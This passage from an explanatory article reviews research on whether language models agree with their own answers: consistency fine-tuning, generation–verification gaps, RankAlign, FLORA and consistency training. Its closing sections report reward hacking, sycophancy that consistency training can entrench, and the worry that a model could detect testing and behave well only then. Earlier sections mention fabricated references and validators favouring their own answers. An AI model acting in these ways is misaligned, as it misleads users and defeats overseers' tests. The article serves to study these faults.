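| Factual questions: consistency | 79.9% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Factual questions: exact match | 66.3% | 67.1% | 67.3% | 67.5% |

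On plan arithmetic, generator accuracy rose by 19 points in round one but had lost most of that gain by round three, while consistency had risen to 97.0%. If half the requests are for a wrong total, which is easy to produce, and the validator is nearly perfect, then a generator that succeeds on 44.1% of requests for a correct total should give about 72% consistency. This rough estimate is close to the 71.2% that the team measured before training. The same calculation for round three gives about 74%, well below the measured 97.0%, so by then the validator must have been accepting nearly all of the generator's failed attempts at a correct total.

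There are two plausible reasons. The task is to change exactly one number, but the validator query checks only whether the sum reaches the total, so an answer that changes two numbers can break the rule and still pass. The validator may also have learned to accept the generator's faulty sums. Its measured accuracy of 96.3% doesn't rule this out, because the team used text-davinci-003 to write the wrong answers for that test, and a validator that is good at spotting another model's mistakes can still be poor at spotting its own.

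On factual questions, consistency rose by more than 16 points, but the accuracy of the generator's answers rose by only about one. If the round-three figures describe the same questions, then on at least 29% of them the model preferred an answer that did not match the reference. Some of those answers were probably right but worded differently, which exact match counts as wrong. Even so, the training mostly taught the model to agree with answers it was already giving.

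Li and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that accuracy improved on average on both sides, by 14% for the generator and 8.5% for the validator. These are percentage points, and they come from different rounds. The generator's average gain was 14 points after round two but only 10 after round three, while the validator's reached 8.5 points in round three. (The abstract gives 16% and 6.3%, which do not match the results in the body of the paper.)

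The generator's gain is also uneven. More than half comes from prompt prioritisation, where the score rose from 41.8% to 85.5% by round two. The average gain across the other five tasks was 7.5 points. GPT-4 graded the prompt prioritisation texts, and its own consistency on that task had been close to chance. Its grades aren't necessarily wrong, but they deserve less weight than the arithmetic scores, which a computer can check exactly.

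The paper's explanation of when accuracy improves fits the worked example. If the generator is much stronger than the validator, or the reverse, the pairs they agree on mostly reflect the stronger side, so only the weaker side can learn from them. Li and colleagues see this in factual questions and style transfer, where the validator improved but the generator did no better than the unfiltered control. Both sides can improve when their strengths are complementary, because the agreeing pairs are then better than either side alone. This happened on arithmetic, prompt prioritisation and harmful questions.

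Most of the improvement in accuracy came in the first round. When the team averaged generator and validator accuracy, every round beat the original model on both accuracy and consistency. They suggest that users choose a round based on how much they value each. To make that choice, a user needs questions with known answers, which the training does not require. On plan arithmetic, someone who looked only at consistency would have chosen round three, gaining 0.1 points in consistency but losing 15 points of generator accuracy.

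## Later tests of agreement, and why models disagree with themselves

When a model rejects its own answer, the 2023 consistency test counts that as a fault, but such rejections can be useful. In the earlier example of a model with 70 right answers out of 100, keeping only the answers its validator accepted raised the share that were right to 90%. Training that model to accept every answer would raise its consistency to 100% but remove this benefit.

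The generation–verification gap is the difference between how accurately a model checks answers and how accurately it produces them. In that example, the validator was right 80% of the time and the gap was 10 points. The gap depends on how often the generator and validator are each correct, whereas GV-consistency depends only on how often they agree. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap. A factual gap resembles the human difference between recognising a name and recalling it. A computational gap exists because, for many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. An aesthetic gap appears when a model prefers better writing than it can produce.

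In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues proposed nearly the reverse, hypothesizing that generative models, unlike people, can produce impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. Their experiments with language and images strongly supported this, though the results varied with the task. Studies from 2025 and 2026 instead found that models checked answers better than they produced them on several kinds of questions with definite answers. Both findings can be true because West and colleagues compared models with people, while the later studies compared two scores of the same model. Together, the findings make it unsafe to infer how well a model checks answers from how well it produces them, or vice versa.

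### Screening answers that nobody can mark

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to use the gap in *UQ*. Liang is one of the 14 authors. They collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange websites for at least two years, to test whether models could solve them. There was no answer key, so other models screened the attempts before human experts reviewed them.

To test whether models could do this, the team sampled 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set written by experts. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of them correctly but was 65% accurate at checking other models' answers. Checking accuracy rose faster than answering accuracy from weaker models to stronger ones.

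The 65% is less impressive than it looks. If a strong model gets only one answer in five right, a validator that rejects everything scores about 80%. The same problem affects the team's main comparison of validators, which used 500 answers from five models. The published percentages imply that only 65 of those answers, or 13%, were right:

| Validator | Accuracy | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted |
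|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple prompt | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3, one simple prompt | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, three-stage check | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three-stage check, both must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |
| Rejecting everything | 87.0% | – | 0% |

In the three-stage check, the validator first predicts the question from the answer and compares its prediction with the real question. It then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. It does each step three times and rejects the answer if any verdict is negative.

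Accuracy is the wrong standard for screening. Even the strictest validator was less accurate than rejecting everything, but it cut 500 answers down to 40, of which 16 were right, so an expert reading those 40 would find right answers three times as often as in the full set. It also rejected the other 49 right answers.

Answers to 144 of the unsolved questions passed the o3 version of the check. When the paper came out, human reviewers had examined 91 of these questions and found correct answers to ten. Failed answers often cited references that don't exist. Newer models are better than all of those tested, so the ten successes are a poor guide to what models can solve in 2026.

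Nie and colleagues also found that models given simple prompts overrated their own answers and those of models from the same company. Gemini strongly favoured its own answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated every model's. The three-stage check with o3 removed most of this bias. The choice of validator also changed which model ranked first, so the team warns against using such validators to rank models.

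A second model can help check an answer without giving a verdict on it. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and measure the probability another model assigns to the words of that answer. In their example, Llama-3-8B says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this signal ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for chance. But when the same two models were paired on TriviaQA questions with supporting text, Llama's own uncertainty did better, by 89% to 77%. The second model helps most when the first is confident and wrong, which is also when self-checking is least likely to help.

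### How a model comes to recognise what it cannot recall

Davidson and colleagues studied where the gap comes from using 150 invented facts, because nobody outside the companies that train the models knows how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data. One invented fact is that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on them.

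The models saw only these statements in training and no questions. In the tests, they had to name the cure, accept Hoibalbali when asked whether it was the cure, and reject a wrong cure. The checking score gives acceptance and rejection equal weight, so a model that always replied "yes" would get 50%.

Every model learned to check answers before it learned to produce them. For a time, a model could reliably recognise the cure but almost never name it. Further training usually closed this gap, though the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed. Davidson and colleagues suggest that checking is easier because it only requires choosing between two replies, whereas naming the cure requires picking the right token from the whole vocabulary several times in a row.

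The team then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to name the cures collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

In another experiment, the team rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer. The models switched to naming the new answer but often still accepted the old one. The new sentences did not mark the old answer as no longer true, and real news rarely does either. Such a model would pass a simple check of its own answers, because it accepts the new answer it names, and the contradiction would appear only when someone asked about the old one.

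To see whether larger models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 on events from 2002 to 2024. They used closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which many sources report; basketball scores, which fewer sources report; and winning lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage. The models did badly at both tasks on the most obscure facts and well at both on the best-covered ones. For facts in between, they were much better at checking than producing them.

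For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time when asked for it, accepted the right score 80% of the time when shown it, and rejected a wrong score 88% of the time. Suppose two fans remember different scores for a game, and one of them is right. If the model's two judgements are independent, it accepts only the right score in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong one in 2%, both in 10%, and neither in 18%. Asking the model about each score is therefore much more useful than asking it for the score, although its answers often don't show which fan is right.

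More reasoning did not close the gap. The team also found some evidence of the outdated-answer problem in music charts, where models were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held the same chart position a week earlier or later.

The evidence from the large models is weaker than that from the invented facts, because media coverage is only a stand-in for training data and some models showed signs of recognising that they were being tested. The evidence from the invented facts is also limited, because the models learned them in fine-tuning rather than in their original training. Still, the same order of events in eight models is good evidence that a gap can arise from ordinary training, without any special fault in how a model judges answers.

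### Scoring every candidate answer

The 2023 test covers only answers that the model itself gives, so it can miss an outdated answer that the model still accepts. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) object to that restriction because developers also use models to judge answers from other sources. They want the generator and validator to agree on every candidate answer, including unlikely ones.

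In one of their examples, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, gives "fruit" as the most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of", but answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It also readily answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, yet gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of".

The team replaces yes-or-no agreement with a comparison of two graded scores, both in log-odds:

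$$\text{generator: } \log \frac{p(\text{answer})}{1-p(\text{answer})} \qquad\qquad \text{validator: } \log \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}$$

They calculate both for a large set of right and wrong candidates and measure the correlation. On the scale used here, 100 means the points lie on a straight rising line and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

RankAlign is also the name of their training method. It takes two question-and-answer pairs, finds which answer the generator considers more probable, and trains the validator to give "Yes" a higher probability for that one. The team also tried the reverse, training the generator to follow the validator. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on category questions such as the one about poodles:

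| Training | Correlation | Validator's separation of right from wrong | Generator's ranking of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 97.0 | 19.4 |
| Adapted consistency fine-tuning | 73.0 | 97.9 | 66.1 |
| RankAlign | 94.2 | 93.5 | 22.1 |
| RankAlign in reverse | 87.1 | 95.6 | 43.1 |

The last column would be 100 if the right answer always ranked first and 50 if it always ranked second. Consistency fine-tuning appears to do very well on this measure, but it also moved wrong answers up, from 1.6 to 17.7 on the same scale.

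This method differed slightly from the 2023 one because the candidates came from a dataset. The team therefore kept those that scored above average with both the generator and the validator, or below average with both. The slight fall in correlation is thus weak evidence about the effect of training on a model's own answers.

RankAlign produced much more agreement, but its validator became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The losses were far greater on TriviaQA, where the correlation for Gemma-2-2B rose from 19.4 to 56.8 but the generator's score for ranking correct answers fell from 52.8 to 9.6, roughly what it would get if the right answer always came tenth. The validator also accepted fewer right answers, 39.8% instead of 63.7%. Two Llama models with 3 billion parameters showed little loss of generator accuracy, so such a drop isn't inevitable. As with plan arithmetic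 in 2023, measuring agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Why rare answers look like disagreements

Three of the four RankAlign authors later identified a problem with comparing generator and validator scores directly. In their 2026 paper, Rodriguez and colleagues use the example of asking a model to name a noble gas. There are seven right answers, and a good validator should give each a probability close to one. A generator can't do this, because its probabilities have to sum to one. It will also give common names higher probabilities, so it may give oganesson a tiny probability even when the validator correctly gives it a high one.

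Their method, FLORA, corrects for this by asking the same model for a wrong answer as well. The corrected score is

$$\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{asked for a right one}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{asked for a wrong one})$$

Here is how it works with invented numbers:

| Answer | Probability when asked for a right answer | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
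| Helium | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 2.3 |
| Hydrogen | 0.01 | 0.2 | −3.0 |

Hydrogen's raw probability is ten times oganesson's, even though hydrogen is not a noble gas. After the correction, helium and oganesson score equally, and hydrogen scores far below both.

The subtraction comes from a theorem about an idealised agent. When asked for a right answer, the agent never gives one that it believes is wrong, and when asked for a wrong answer, it never gives one that it believes is right. The probability that it names oganesson as a right answer is then its confidence that oganesson is right, multiplied by how often it would choose oganesson if it believed that. The same reasoning applies to wrong answers. Dividing one result by the other gives

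$$\frac{p(\text{valid})}{1-p(\text{valid})} = \frac{p(\text{answer} \mid \text{asked for a right one})}{p(\text{answer} \mid \text{asked for a wrong one})} \times r$$

The left side is the validator's odds. The factor r compares how readily the agent picks the answer as a wrong one when it believes the answer is wrong with how readily it picks the answer as a right one when it believes the answer is right. FLORA assumes that r is close to 1. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to check because r is intractable to estimate even in fairly simple cases.

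The noble gas example suggests that the assumption is often false but may not need to be true. If the agent chose evenly among the 118 chemical elements, it would pick any given right answer one time in seven and any given wrong answer one time in 111, which makes r about 0.06. But FLORA only compares answers to the same question, and a factor that is the same for all of them doesn't change their order. The ranking would go wrong if r varied a lot between answers, for example because some are especially tempting mistakes.

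The correction removes some of the apparent disagreement before any training. On category questions, it raised the correlation for Gemma-2-9b-it from 31.5 to 48.0. FLORA then trains the generator to rank answers as the validator does, whereas RankAlign trains the validator to match the generator. FLORA also uses some answers labelled right or wrong, which consistency fine-tuning did not need.

IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as including ten placeholders in an email. On this test, a simpler version of FLORA, which subtracts the answer's log-probability without any prompt, raised the correlation for Gemma-2-9b-it from 35.5 to 62.8. The version that includes a request for a wrong answer scored only 34.4, but it was the best method on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, with 76.3 for Gemma-4-31b-it. The theorem therefore has mixed support, and the IFEval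 test had only 20 prompts.

An adapted version of consistency fine-tuning, again with supplied candidates, had erratic results. It cut the IFEval correlation for Gemma-2-9b-it to 0.8, but raised the HumanEval correlation for Gemma-4-31b-it from 22.4 to 49.0. The starting figure of 22.4 is unusually low because it includes the simpler correction, which lowered the untrained model's correlation on this task from 34.1.

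Rodriguez and colleagues also say they haven't shown that FLORA improves a model's top answer, the one it gives under greedy decoding. FLORA made models better at ranking a fixed list of candidates, which matters when a model is judging answers or searching through many attempts. Someone who asks one question and reads one reply may notice no difference.

The FLORA paper lists contrastive decoding among earlier methods that use a similar subtraction, and notes that none of them aimed at consistency. Contrastive decoding needs two models, whereas FLORA compares the same model under two prompts. Both subtractions remove the credit an answer gets just for being common to write. FLORA also scores only a fixed list of sensible candidates, which excludes absurd tokens like "NetMessage". A decoder that built text from FLORA's score would probably need something like contrastive decoding's plausibility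 constraint.

### Consistency as a goal of training

In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman, Liang and colleagues extended the consistency test to companies' own rules. They wrote prompts to test each of the behaviour guidelines published by three companies. A company's model responded to each prompt, then judged whether its own response followed the guideline. Anthropic's models scored 81.6%, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

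These scores are not directly comparable with those of 2023. A model that approved of everything it wrote would get 100%, whereas the 2023 test used random requests to prevent this. The scores also don't rank the companies fairly, since each was tested on different rules. A low score can reflect a badly worded rule. Under one OpenAI guideline, models should help prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice, and the judges marked down responses that explained how to perform CPR.

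Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train for consistency in general. (This is Belinda Li, not Xiang Lisa Li.) Standard training scores each response separately, so it can miss faults that are visible only when comparing responses. Their main example is sycophancy, where a reply that agrees with the user may look reasonable until the same model gives the opposite reply to a user with the opposite opinion.

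They propose a function φ that scores related responses together, for example 0 if two responses are consistent and −1 if they conflict. Training would then maximise

$$\text{ordinary objective} + \lambda \times \text{average of } \varphi$$

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The 2023 method fits this scheme as a single kind of φ, enforced by filtering and fine-tuning. Pres and colleagues argue that the approach is practical because it is easier to see that two responses conflict than to write a consistent response from scratch.

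They also raise two objections. A model could avoid contradictions by giving vague, overcautious answers, so they keep the ordinary objective. Strong pressure for consistency might also encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it notice when people are testing it and behave well only then. They respond that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee. That is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

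Pres and colleagues cite a study whose results complicate their case. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, none of them the 2023 method. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but it usually made sycophancy worse. Only 25% of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, a user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, and a sycophantic model would agree, although the answer is 7.

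Africa and Mani's explanation is that reward hacking takes many forms and breaks down easily, whereas agreement with the user is stable even when the wording changes, so a method that rewards stability can strengthen it. When they trained models on their own answers without selecting for consistency, sycophancy barely changed, which suggests that the selection caused the increase.

The starting model mattered as well. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models without chat training, but had almost no net effect in chat-trained ones. Africa and Mani recommend dealing with sycophancy before training for consistency, and repeating the safety tests afterwards.
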